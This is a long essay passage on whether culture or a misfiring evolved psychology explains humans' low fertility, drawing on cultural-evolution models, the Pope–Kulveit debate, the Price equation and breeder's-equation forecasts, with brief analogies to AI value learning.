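Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* developed the theory much further. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed it for The New York Review of Books in 1986, explained it with two simple models. In the first, children learn a trait from either parent, and it spreads if people who have it raise more children. In the second, people imitate successful members of their group, such as professors who draw large audiences, and the number of children doesn't matter. The two models correspond to v = 1 and v = 0 in the illustration, which only mixes them. The book also covers conformists,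 who observe many people and adopt the most common trait, and how genes for such habits of learning could have evolved.

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman published an earlier set of models in 1981. Maynard Smith thought their work excellent but preferred the 1985 book, partly because it covered more kinds of model and more evidence from the social sciences. Rogers wrote in *Does Biology Constrain Culture* (1988) that both books showed culture can lead to different outcomes than genes alone would, but that neither settled how far it does. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman also left out the joint evolution of genes and culture. The small model above leaves it out too, and does not rule out people evolving a stronger desire for children.

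Maynard Smith doubted that theories of this kind could explain very much. Genetics rules out many outcomes because mutations aren't directed at what an organism needs, organisms don't inherit what their parents learned, and genes come equally from two parents and from nobody else. None of these constraints applies to culture, so a theorist who can choose who learns from whom, and why, can account for almost any outcome. The spread condition has this weakness too unless someone measures v, b and s independently.

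### The rival account: an evolved psychology that misfires

Many evolutionary psychologists think people stray from fitness because their evolved psychology misfires in new surroundings, not because of culture. They extend the usual account of sweetness and sucralose to status, sex and family life.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) provide the theory behind this in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They imagine jukeboxes that all hold the same records and play one according to local conditions. Every jukebox in Brazil plays one tune and every jukebox in England another, without any copying between them. Tooby and Cosmides call such differences evoked culture, and they think that much of what social scientists attribute to transmission is evoked. They accept that transmission also happens, but they argue that general learning mechanisms are inefficient, so selection should favour specialised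 ones for problems that every generation faces.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer's work on the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon is consistent with this. A Fang child has to hear from others that there are ghosts, but once she understands that ghosts have minds, nobody needs to tell her that they can see her or that they want things. Steven Pinker similarly traces the quality of inventions and works of art to the minds that made them. He writes that models of transmission "explain how ideas become popular, but not where ideas come from."

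Boyd and Richerson argue that individual minds don't produce most complex culture, though they agree that all learning depends on a richly structured inborn psychology and that inventors don't work at random. The mariner's compass began as polished magnetic spoons used by Chinese diviners. Over several centuries, people at both ends of Eurasia introduced a floating needle, then a pin bearing, a card with 32 points and a liquid filling. There also can't be an inborn module for kayaks, because Arctic conditions varied too much for selection to build one. Hunters learned to make kayaks with general abilities that work equally well for snow houses or oil lamps, and people who learn with such general abilities are bound to pick up some bad ideas. Harmful beliefs should therefore turn up in old, stable societies as well as in modern ones.

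This answer is more convincing for skills such as building kayaks than for decisions about having children. Boyd and Richerson accept that selection builds precise mechanisms for problems that every ancestor faced, such as avoiding inbreeding and choosing a mate. Raising children was just as universal, so selection could have made people readily learn boat-building from others but resist their influence about having children. Boyd and Richerson could reply that people follow custom because the best way to organise a family depends on local conditions. That is plausible for when to marry, but less so for whether to want children at all.

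The two accounts also overlap. In a small foraging band, the people most worth copying were probably raising plenty of children, so an inborn tendency to copy them would have served fitness. In a modern city, the same tendency leads people to copy those who delayed having children for their careers. An evolutionary psychologist could fairly call that a misfire, although it only happens because values pass from person to person.

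### What would tell them apart

The clearest test would compare two communities with the same wages, housing and access to contraception that differ only in whom people learn from. In one, children would learn almost entirely from their parents, and in the other, mostly from teachers, friends and celebrities. If novel surroundings are enough to make people with an evolved psychology have small families, both communities should end up with them, but if small families depend on learning from people other than parents, only the second should.

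In Hanson's extracts, Richerson and Boyd point to the Amish and the Hutterites, Anabaptist Christian groups who have kept large families despite substantial wealth. They argue that Anabaptist customs block the kind of cultural evolution that lowered fertility almost everywhere else in modern societies. These groups show that wealth alone doesn't bring small families. But the Amish also restrict schooling and many technologies, so they differ from their neighbours in their material surroundings as well as in whom they learn from. A supporter of the misfiring account could say that the Amish still have large families because they live in a less novel world.

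Irons (2009), in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, agrees that modern low fertility is maladaptive but thinks that misfiring explains it well enough. To convince him otherwise, Richerson and Boyd would need to find harmful customs that are more widespread and have lasted longer. They had proposed belief in witchcraft as an example, and described the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed so many supposed witches that they nearly died out. Irons finds this case persuasive, but the Gebusi are one small group. Elsewhere, he suggests, accusing someone of witchcraft may be a way to get rid of a rival, which may well increase the accuser's fitness.

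The shape of an adoption curve may not show whether people learned a practice from one another. Joseph Henrich argued in 2001 that social learning produces the S-shaped curve typical of new products and practices, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and that learning from the environment does not. But Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, report an objection by the philosopher Tim Lewens. Henrich's definition of environmental learning includes information people gain through their social surroundings, so the two categories overlap and either could produce the curve. A graph of small families spreading through a country would be ambiguous in the same way. Researchers need to know who learned from whom, and whether people with the same income but different contacts changed at different times. Research on falling birth rates comes closest to providing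 this evidence.

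## Is culture an optimizer, or only a channel between learners?

The claim that culture shaped human values can mean two things. Culture might be only a channel that carries what one generation has learned to the next. The values in it would then come from what individual people found rewarding, so the learning explanation would still cover them indirectly. Or culture might itself be an optimizer, a process that selects the beliefs and values that spread best. A value could then become common even if it did little for the people who held it.

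Quintin Pope and Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about this in 2023. They mainly discussed abilities, particularly why humans became so much more capable than other apes in a period too short for much genetic change. Supporters of Soares's "sharp left turn" hypothesis treat that jump as a precedent for AI.

### Pope: culture lets learning accumulate

Pope thinks human capabilities jumped because culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Each generation then had better material to learn from, much as developers can train a new AI model on the output of an older one. His explanation doesn't require a sudden change in the brain.

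He supports this with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × 631 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Suppose also that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture:

1.26 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 126,000 updates

In the same time, natural selection makes one update, as differences in reproduction change the mix of genes. Pope rounds the figures to 1.2 billion and 100,000 and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

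The rate of two updates a second hardly matters. He means it as a conservative guess, and leaving out eight hours of sleep a night would lower the result by only a third.

The one-in-10,000 figure matters more, because the result is proportional to it and he offers no measurement of it. If one part in ten million survives, culture is about 126 times as fast as selection, and at one part in a billion it is only slightly faster. It is also unclear what the fraction should count. Most of what a child learns is either old knowledge that every generation has to learn again, such as how to talk, or of no use to her descendants, such as where the family keeps the spoons. Culture advances only through what she adds to shared knowledge, and one commenter on the exchange pointed out that most people never add anything.

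The calculation's weakest assumption is that one brain update and one generation of selection carry comparable amounts of information. Pope suggests that the brain update is probably the better of the two. But a brain update may adjust only a few connections after a mildly surprising noise, while a generation of selection reflects the births and deaths of a whole population and can slightly shift the frequencies of many genes at once. The calculation makes it plausible that culture is much faster than selection, and Kulveit agrees that it is. However, it only estimates how much learning gets through and doesn't address what determines which learning does.

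### Kulveit: other species already had channels

Kulveit regards this version of evolutionary history as between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals pass things to their offspring in many ways besides genes. Mothers influence their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, parents hand on useful microbes, young animals imitate adults, and beavers leave dams. Such routes have evolved repeatedly because they are so useful. If passing on more of what brains learn were enough to bring a huge gain, it would be odd for only one species to have achieved it.

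He also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of monkey cortex, which he takes as a sign that monkeys already have plenty of capacity for learning by imitation. But neuroscientists disagree about what mirror neurons do, and monkeys imitate much less than children do.

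Insects provide better evidence. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a string-pulling technique spread from one knowledgeable bumblebee to most of the foragers in its colony. The bees seem to need only ordinary associative learning, through which they learn that the presence of other bees predicts a reward. They stop following other bees when experimenters make them a less reliable guide, and they avoid anything associated with other bees when experimenters pair other bees with bitter substances. The bees could pass on a new behaviour but rarely produce one, since virtually none of them could work out string-pulling alone.

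Pope replied that the older channels were full. One can write his reply with G(t) for the genetic information that a species has accumulated by generation t:

full channel: total information = G(t) + c

growing channel: total information = G(t) + C(t)

A full channel gives every generation the same head start, c. If the channel can carry more each generation, C(t) keeps rising and soon outpaces G(t), because brains learn quickly. Kulveit doubts that the channels were full. He thinks monkeys could already transmit as much as their brains can learn, but transmit less because the drawbacks of transmitting more would outweigh the benefits.

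In his own account, the decisive event came when pieces of culture began to spread by themselves. He borrows R from epidemiology to mean the average number of new copies that each existing copy produces. A habit with an R below 1 dies out. Once R for human culture passed 1, a second evolutionary search began, running across many brains at once and continuing after they died. Its discoveries included fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists.

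A thought experiment shows how this differs from a wider channel. In a fantasy world, an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. The string holds no more information than 16 typed characters, so an animal that can learn a short song could pass it on. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings of that length, and a species could go for millions of years without finding the right one. When somebody finds it, abilities jump at once, with no change in brains or in how much they can transmit.

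Kulveit doesn't claim that anything so neat happened. He argues that nobody knows whether the human jump was more like finding a string or widening a pipe, so Pope can't be confident of his mechanism. Studying people today may not help much, because their genes have been adapting to culture for about ten thousand generations. Children absorb knowledge far better than young chimpanzees do, but that may be a result of culture rather than its cause, just as chihuahuas are harmless because of domestication and not because their wolf ancestors were unusually harmless.

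### Whether language makes the difference

Jacob Cannell, a commenter, thought Kulveit's list of channels missed the point. He argued that civilisation could begin only when people passed on enough new knowledge to outweigh what was lost when people died. Hormones and dams can't carry general knowledge about the world, and Cannell thought that doing so requires symbolic language.

Singh and colleagues give this some support. Language lets learners ask about what they don't understand, and lets experienced people explain and justify what they do. But they treat communication as one of several things that help culture accumulate, along with inventiveness, flexible behaviour and the ability to imagine the future. People who can picture a distant benefit may be more willing to take on a long apprenticeship. In the New Guinean village of Langda, boys start learning to make adzes at 12 or 13 and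 may take ten years or more to reach the highest level of skill.

Kulveit answered that language fits his account better than Pope's, because it improves how information is encoded more than the capacity to carry it. Similarly, old telephone wires could carry far more than voice calls used, and adding a modem at each end suddenly let people send more over the same wire. He added that people have taught sign language to apes, so ape brains must already have had some of the capacity. Researchers dispute how far the apes' signing amounts to language.

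The archaeological record doesn't clearly support either view. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, spread out of Africa about 55,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, in several places independently. Slow, self-reinforcing accumulation could produce this pattern, and so could a series of lucky discoveries. A single discovery would not easily explain why farming took so long to begin and then began several times.

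Pope later conceded that the jump probably needed other factors too, and claimed only that a large reserve of wasted learning was one of them. Kulveit complained that this made the claim more likely to be true but less informative, which seems fair. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since a search can only keep what can be passed on.

### Evolution, brains and culture

Near the end of his reply, Kulveit accepts that genetic evolution and the brain are a reasonably good example of an outer and an inner optimizer, but says that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except humans. "Aligned" here can only mean that the animals' behaviour usually serves their fitness, since no animal aims at fitness as such. If he is right, an inner optimizer doesn't by itself cause a large divergence, and something peculiar to humans must have contributed. Culture is an obvious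 candidate, though he doesn't draw that inference himself.

The comparison with other species doesn't isolate the effect of culture, because humans have also changed their surroundings far more than other animals have. Animals make mistakes in new surroundings too. Without learning it from each other, male jewel beetles in Australia have tried to mate with brown beer bottles, which look to them like very large females.

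Kulveit also denies that the brain is an outer optimizer with culture as its inner optimizer. He gives no reasons, but there are some. An outer optimizer produces an inner one by trying candidates and keeping those that do well on its own criterion, and no brain selects cultures this way. Culture is also spread across many brains, existed before any brain now alive, and influences what each of them comes to want. It would therefore be misleading to picture culture nested inside the brain and the brain nested inside evolution.

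### Selection and transformation

To be an optimizer like evolution, culture needs variation, inheritance that makes new versions resemble the ones they came from, and a criterion that determines which versions persist. Culture clearly has variation, but people may change what they learn so much that it is hard to tell whether the other two conditions hold.

The Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970, helps to separate these effects. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to a population of singers. For any trait that can be put on a scale,

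w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is one person's value of the trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next.
- w is a person's cultural fitness, the number of learners they influence, and w̄ is its average.
- cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if people with a high z influence more learners and negative if they influence fewer. This is the selection term.
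- E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz, where Δz is the difference between learners and the person they learned from. This is the transmission term.

The equation only divides up a change that has already happened, so it can't predict anything. It is useful because the two terms can have opposite signs.

Suppose two adults think four children is the right number and two think two is, so the average ideal is 3. Each adult who favours two children teaches three learners, and each who favours four teaches one. The average w is then 2, and the selection term is −1. If every learner copies exactly, the transmission term is 0 and the average falls to 2.5. But suppose the learners enjoy babies so much that each wants 0.75 more children than their teacher did. The transmission term is then 1.5 and the selection term is still −1, so the total is 0.5 and the average rises to 3.25, even though selection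 favours small families as strongly as before.

Nettle makes the same point by simulating how unpredictable the songs of 1,000 singers are over 20 generations, with five teachers for every learner. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who don't simplify the songs any further. In another, learners choose teachers at random, but they forget some of the surprising passages and replace them with something more obvious. In a third, difficult songs bring prestige and attract more learners, but the learners simplify the songs by more than enough to cancel this effect. Songs get simpler in all three simulations, and the graphs of average unpredictability look almost identical.

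The spread of an appealing value through a population is therefore not enough to show that cultural selection favoured it. Biologists can usually infer selection from the spread of a gene, because organisms copy DNA accurately and mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, which keeps the transmission term near zero.

Laboratory experiments suggest that transformation can have a large effect in culture. In a transmission chain, one participant hears a story and retells it to the next, who hears only that retelling before passing the story on. Each participant has exactly one learner, so there can be no selection. The material still changes quickly and in consistent directions, and similar chains have produced regular grammar and the kinds of rhythm that recur in music around the world. Nettle also cites a study by Eriksson and Coultas that measured both selection and transformation.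 People were more likely to choose disgusting stories to read, and their retellings also favoured disgusting content. But a wish for children doesn't depend on memory the way a tune or a story does, so transformation may matter less for values.

The equation can also be used to restate the dispute between Pope and Kulveit, although neither uses it. If each generation uses its own learning to improve what it receives, as Pope supposes, that improvement belongs in the transmission term. The search Kulveit describes belongs mainly in the selection term. Only selection fits the definition of an optimizer as a process that keeps higher-scoring alternatives. Pure transformation also has a direction, but that direction comes from the habits of individual minds and doesn't require one variant to outcompete another.

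### When culture lowers genetic fitness

Nettle then applies the equation to a trait g, which is how fully people do whatever leads to reproductive success in their environment:

w̄ Δḡ = β var(g) + E(w Δg)

Here var(g), the variance of g, measures how much people differ in g, and β is how much cultural influence rises for each unit of g. If people copy the healthy and prosperous, β may be positive, and cultural selection then raises genetic fitness. If gaining influence means having fewer children, as Boyd and Richerson argued for the professions, β is negative and cultural selection lowers genetic fitness. Nettle mentions this as a possible explanation for small families.

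Nettle argues that the transmission term tends to raise genetic fitness. People have evolved preferences for practices that served their ancestors' fitness, and these preferences reshape whatever they learn. When culture is adaptive for this reason, genetic selection on the mind is the cause. He sees much of the quarrel between cultural evolutionists and evolutionary psychologists as a disagreement about which term is larger.

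The spread condition (1 − v)b > vs assumes exact copying, so it leaves out the pull of learners' inborn tastes. A value that meets the condition could still fail to spread if learners keep changing it towards those tastes. But the pull is towards what used to serve fitness, which may no longer raise the number of children.

### Inheritance as an idealization

Nettle doubts that people inherit culture except in a metaphorical or idealized sense. He imagines two people working on a theory. One suggests an idea, the other drafts a paper, the first notices that the theory needs revision, and the second changes her next talk. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the ancestor, and it makes no sense to count how many people learned from each. The classic models avoid this problem by assuming that people acquire each trait once in their lives and have no effect on the person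 they got it from.

That assumption works well enough for the sounds of a native language, which children learn early and without debate, but badly for moral and political views, which people revise throughout their lives by talking to each other. The values that the cultural explanation needs to account for are more like moral views than speech sounds, which is a problem for that explanation.

One could instead treat each performance of a song as the thing that has ancestors, since a later performance can't influence an earlier one. But a performance may draw a little on hundreds of others, and Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. This approach also makes people the environment in which songs do well or badly, rather than the inheritors of culture.

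It can even be unclear what counts as a copy. Nichols and colleagues report that researchers in the field generally deny that cultural transmission is replication, although many still rely on "high-fidelity copying" to explain how complex culture arises. They repeat an example in which Andrew sings a line and Tim tries to copy him. If Tim changes the key and some of the words, it isn't obvious whether he has copied the line. Culture has no level of description equivalent to the DNA sequences that biologists can compare.

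These objections show that cultural selection is hard to measure, but not that it doesn't occur. The Price equation doesn't require exact copies. If learners' mistakes are random, they tend to cancel out, which keeps the transmission term near zero. And people who influence each other can still differ in how many others they persuade.

It is less clear that culture has a criterion for selection. Nettle considers populist policies that appeal on first hearing but don't hold up under argument. Their spread depends on the ratio of sound-bites to reasoned conversations, so the same policy could have high cultural fitness in one society and low fitness in another. Variants may also spread by drift. Nichols and colleagues describe neutral models, in which people are equally likely to adopt any variant and only chance and innovation change the mix. A researcher who claims that culture selected a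 value has to show that a neutral model wouldn't have produced the same result.

### What an argument about AI needs

Neither Pope nor Kulveit works out which of these properties the cultural version of the evolution argument would require. The table is an inference from their exchange and from Nettle's analysis.

| Property | Does human culture have it? | Does the argument about AI need a counterpart? |
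|---|---|---|
| Learners acquire values from other learners | Yes | Yes |
| Selection or biased transformation favours some values for reasons other than the original criterion | Very probably, but the size of the effect is uncertain | Yes |
| Exact copying | Rarely | No |
| Clear lines of descent | For a few traits, such as the sounds of a language | No, though selection is hard to measure without them |
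| One stable criterion | Nobody has shown this | Only to predict which values will spread |
| Culture is an inner optimizer that the brain produced | Kulveit denies it | No |

A channel that carried values without selecting or changing them wouldn't be enough for the argument. Both terms of the Price equation would be zero, and the population would keep its starting mix of values, apart from drift. But biased transformation could move values away from the original criterion even without selection, so the argument doesn't depend on culture being an optimizer.

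Whether cultural change comes mainly from transformation or from selection matters for predicting how values will change. If it comes mainly from transformation, researchers can learn a good deal by studying one learner at a time and seeing how it changes what it receives. If it comes mainly from selection, they also have to find out which learners influence the most others, which they can't do by studying a single learner.

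## Why has selection not corrected the divergence?

A couple with four children contributes more genes to the next generation than a couple with one. If part of the difference in family size is genetic, natural selection should gradually produce people who want larger families, or who are harder to persuade to have smaller ones. So far, any such change has been too small to see in birth rates.

Selection seems to favour larger families today. Parents with few children can invest more in each, and if this gave them more grandchildren, selection would have nothing to correct. But *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found that small families improved the social position of later generations while leaving the parents with fewer descendants in the long run. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran,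 2016), a review of the field, also found no evidence that small families make up their loss later. The remaining question is why selection's effect is so slow or so weak.

### Milk and the speed of genes

In gene–culture coevolution, culture changes which genes are favoured, and the genes that spread then affect what people can do. The usual example is lactase persistence. Most mammals make much less lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning, but many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals go on making it all their lives. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, point out that lactase persistence is unlikely to have helped anyone without fresh milk. The European version of the gene was very rare or absent in early Neolithic central Europe.

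Lactase persistence was common by the Middle Ages. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* estimates that 72 per cent of people in medieval Germany were lactase persistent, close to the 71–80 per cent in Germany and Austria today. The paper dates the selection in Europe to between about 3000 BC and AD 1200.

The strength of selection is harder to establish. Biologists express it as a selection coefficient, s, the proportion by which carriers of a gene leave more offspring than other people. From modern Finnish genomes, *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps* estimates an s of 0.025, with a range from 0.003 to 0.19, while an earlier estimate was between 0.09 and 0.19. In the simplest model, selection multiplies the odds of finding the gene by 1 + s in every generation:

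p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

where p is the gene's frequency in one generation and p′ its frequency in the next. The table applies this to a gene that starts at 1 per cent, with 25 years to a generation. The starting frequency is only an assumption. The end point of 50 per cent is roughly the medieval level, because one copy of the gene is enough for a person to digest milk, and 72 per cent of people have at least one copy when the gene's frequency is about 47 per cent.

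| Selection coefficient (s) | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 186 | about 4,650 |
| 0.09 | 53 | about 1,330 |
| 0.19 | 26 | about 660 |

The lowest estimate fits the ancient DNA quite well, since 168 such generations passed between 3000 BC and AD 1200. But selection may not have been equally strong throughout. *Fast and Accurate Estimation of Selection Coefficients and Allele Histories* introduces CLUES2, a method that uses both ancient and modern DNA and can estimate a separate coefficient for each period. Researchers also disagree about what the advantage was. Most assume it was being able to drink milk without stomach trouble, but Curtis (2023) argues in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection* that most people without lactase persistence can drink milk freely. He suggests that the extra calories from milk sugar may have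 mattered more.

Even with the highest selection coefficient, the gene takes more than six centuries to become common. In the lactase example, people also went on keeping cows for thousands of years, which gave selection time to adapt them to that change. Modern family life may not stay the same for that long.

### Measured rates of change

Pope's estimate that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes rests on assumptions about brain updates. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured change directly, using 573 rates from archaeology and 503 from animals. The archaeological rates describe objects, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, and the biological ones describe animals' bodies. He expressed both in darwins:

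rate = ln(x₂/x₁) / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years.

Biological and cultural change both look faster over short periods, because over long ones a trait may grow, shrink and grow again. Perreault therefore compared them over equal intervals and found that culture changed faster, with a larger difference over longer intervals. Over one year, a typical animal trait changed by about 1.4 per cent and a typical technology by 2.2 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the figures were 6 per cent and 42 per cent.

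Scientific American reports that a later study by Leroi, of Imperial College London, and his colleagues found even less of a difference, with modern culture changing at about the same pace as many animal populations. But biologists had studied those animals in the hope of seeing evolution within decades, so their pace is probably the upper limit for organic change.

Neither result shows that human genes can change as fast as human culture. Many of the fastest-evolving animals breed within months, while people take 20 years or more. When Perreault measured change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years, culture changed faster over every interval. He also warns that his findings may not extend to social norms, and that archaeologists tend to miss the most rapid changes because they can't tell them from the arrival of a new population. Birth records are a better guide than artifacts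 to changes in values about family size.

### The breeder's equation

Lactase persistence depends mainly on one gene, and selection had to wait for it to become common. Family size probably depends on many genes that already vary, so selection can start to change it at once. Animal breeders predict the change in such a trait with a short formula:

R = h²S

R is the response, or how much the trait's average changes in one generation. S is the selection differential, or the parents' average, weighted by number of offspring, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability h² determines how much of that difference reaches the offspring.

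Suppose four women have 0, 2, 2 and 4 children. The average is 2. But of the eight children, four grew up in the family of four, and the other four in families of two, so the average child comes from a family of 3. S is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. For family size in general,

S = variance / mean

and here both are 2. If h² is 0.2, then R = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the next generation will have 2.2 children on average.

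The example's rate of 0.2 children per generation is fast for evolution but slow compared with social change. In South Korea, women had about six children each in 1960 and about 1.1 in 2005, a fall of almost five children in less than two generations. Selection at the example's rate would have added only 0.4 over two generations, so it could have been happening throughout without anyone noticing. At that rate, a return from 1.1 to 2.1, the level at which each generation replaces itself, would take five generations, or about 125 years.

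### Two assumptions

The forecast requires the heritability of fertility to be stable, and past data give little reason to expect that. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the decline in birth rates and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it. This is probably because a genetic inclination to want many or few children makes little difference until couples can choose how many to have. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* also found that heritability fluctuated widely from decade to decade and was higher when people had fewer children. If heritability also falls when people have more children, a recovery in birth rates would reduce the heritability that drives it.

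Some estimates may also be too high. The Icelandic figures come from doubling the correlation between relatives, a method that counts anything children learn from their parents as genetic. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and doubled this to get a heritability of about 0.4. Twin studies are better at separating genes from upbringing, and Collins and Page report that in these studies shared upbringing generally explains less of the variation in modern family size than genes do.

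The other assumption is that the environment stays the same. Before the decline in birth rates, wealthier people tended to have more children, but today wealthier women, at least, tend to have fewer. A gene that helps its carriers grow rich could have spread for centuries and then started to disappear. Collins and Page mention several future changes that might make their forecast wrong in a similar way, including robots that alter people's working lives and virtual reality attractive enough to replace much human company.

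### Forecasts of a recovery

Collins and Page added the breeder's equation to the United Nations population model of the time, which assumed that once a country's birth rate had fallen, it would fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced the average with inheritance, at a heritability of 0.3. The table compares their median projections of children per woman in 2095–2100.

| Region | UN-style model | With inheritance |
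|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

World population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5 per cent chance of levelling off this century.

Much of this follows from Collins and Page's simplifying assumption that family sizes have a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. S is then always 1, and the model adds 0.3 children per generation to every country that has completed its decline, regardless of how many children people there already have. Over the rest of the century, that comes to about 0.85 children per woman. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* calls the paper "permeated with strong assumptions" but the idea highly plausible.

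Collins and Richards made an earlier forecast of this kind in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012). They took a then-recent rise in rich countries' birth rates as the start of a broad recovery to above replacement level, but birth rates in most of those countries have since fallen again.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) model competition between culture and inheritance in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. As Colleran explains their model, people inherit a preference for a high- or low-fertility way of life from their parents, but they can adopt only a way of life they have seen someone living. At the start, 80 per cent would prefer the low-fertility one, but nobody has seen it. Once it appears, it spreads quickly and the birth rate collapses. The minority who prefer large families keep having them, and after enough generations their descendants dominate.

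In a second version, people can have several preferences that affect fertility and may differ from their parents. New low-fertility ways of life therefore keep attracting people whose parents resisted the earlier ones, and the birth rate can stay low indefinitely. In a rough calculation with the breeder's equation, if selection adds 0.2 children per generation, new ways of life need to remove only 0.2 to cancel it.

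### Why large families may not take over

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that no stream of new lifestyles is needed either. Suppose women of a high-fertility type have F daughters each, and a fraction p of those daughters remain of that type. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

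p × F < 1

In one of their examples, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom stay high-fertility, while low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. These rates imply that the population settles at about three-quarters high-fertility women and still shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation.

They also show that the most fertile groups are having fewer children. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. The same average fell in all 16 groups when they divided Indian women by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. In the United States, completed family size fell by about 20 per cent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among both the religious and the non-religious.

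The argument about switching is stronger against learned preferences than genetic ones. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that fixed switching rates don't fit standard genetics, because how reliably a child inherits a parent's trait depends partly on how common the trait is among possible partners, though the population still shrinks in a version of their model with two sexes and changing rates. The falling birth rates show that the environment is still changing, which Collins and Page would concede, but not what selection would do if the environment stopped changing.

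### Recovery through teaching

A high birth rate can also return without any genetic change, if communities with large families teach their children to want large families too. The Amish and Hutterites are familiar examples. Colleran notes that in closed groups like these, a young woman hears much the same about family life from everyone she knows.

Either kind of recovery would make parents' and children's family sizes similar, but people leaving the community would affect the two differently. Suppose Miriam, one of eight children, moves to a city at 18 and gives up her parents' faith. If her siblings' large families reflect inherited inclinations, she probably shares some of them and may pass them on to children in the city. If they reflect what the community teaches, she and her descendants no longer contribute to the community's growth once she leaves.

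Growth through teaching therefore depends on how many children stay. If a community's women average six children, about three of them daughters, it meets the condition p × F > 1 as long as more than a third of the daughters stay and keep having large families. If women average 2.4 children, more than five in six daughters must stay and have as many children as their mothers did. Less strict religious groups may not meet this condition. Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

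In a closed community, children learn mostly from their parents and from people who share their parents' values. Under the spread condition given earlier, this makes it hard for a value to spread if it leads its holders to have fewer children. If such communities came to make up most of the population, culture would again promote genetic fitness, even though the genes had changed little.

### Hanson: selection among cultures has weakened

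Hanson doubts that culture now corrects itself. In *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering* he compares genetic evolution to a sturdy tricycle and cultural evolution to a fast but unreliable car. People can soon see whether a new way of fishing works, but the effects of norms about marriage, work or children take generations to appear. In the past, he argues, societies with harmful norms tended to lose out to others, which kept such norms in check. Over the last few centuries that selection has become much weaker, and the world's cultures have become more alike, which leaves less variation for it to act on. Meanwhile people demand changes in basic norms faster than ever. He regards falling fertility as the strongest sign that the changes are going wrong.

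Hanson calls this process cultural drift. He includes both chance changes and changes that activists campaign for and majorities welcome, as long as the result isn't subject to selection among whole cultures. Selection among variants inside a culture may be as strong as ever, since the values of educated professionals can spread without any rival society disappearing. So Hanson is mainly describing the loss of selection among whole cultures, which happened to favour survival.

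Colleran supports Hanson on one point, describing the worldwide move to small families as one of the most striking cultural convergences in history. But Hanson doesn't measure how strong selection among cultures was or is. Some critics, including his colleague Bryan Caplan, expect selection to end the population decline. Hanson finds it suspicious that selection would start to reverse the fall in fertility now, when it hasn't over the last few centuries. The lack of a reversal so far is weak evidence against selection raising fertility by 0.2 children per generation, because a large cultural fall would hide a rise of that size.

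Other critics question whether most changes in values are harmful. A cross-cultural researcher replied to Hanson that societies settle on different norms because they face different problems, so nobody can rank the norms without specifying the conditions. Hanson answers that some norms do suit each set of conditions better than others, and that change without selection will mostly lead away from them. One reader of the sports car essay expects a crisis to remove the harmful norms, as he thinks has happened before. This would also be a kind of selection, though a very harmful one.

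### A lag or a lasting state?

On the misfiring account, low fertility is an adaptive lag. People have had modern wealth and contraception for at most 200 years, which Colleran notes is too short for genes to adapt. On this view, the gap should eventually close, as it did when some dairying populations evolved to digest milk as adults. But if culture keeps changing, selection will always be adapting people to past conditions, and the gap could persist.

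Birth rates don't yet show which of these two possibilities is correct. Both predict the large fall seen so far, which hides at most a small genetic response. Their predictions would differ if family life stayed much the same for five or ten generations, but it hasn't been that stable since birth rates began to fall.

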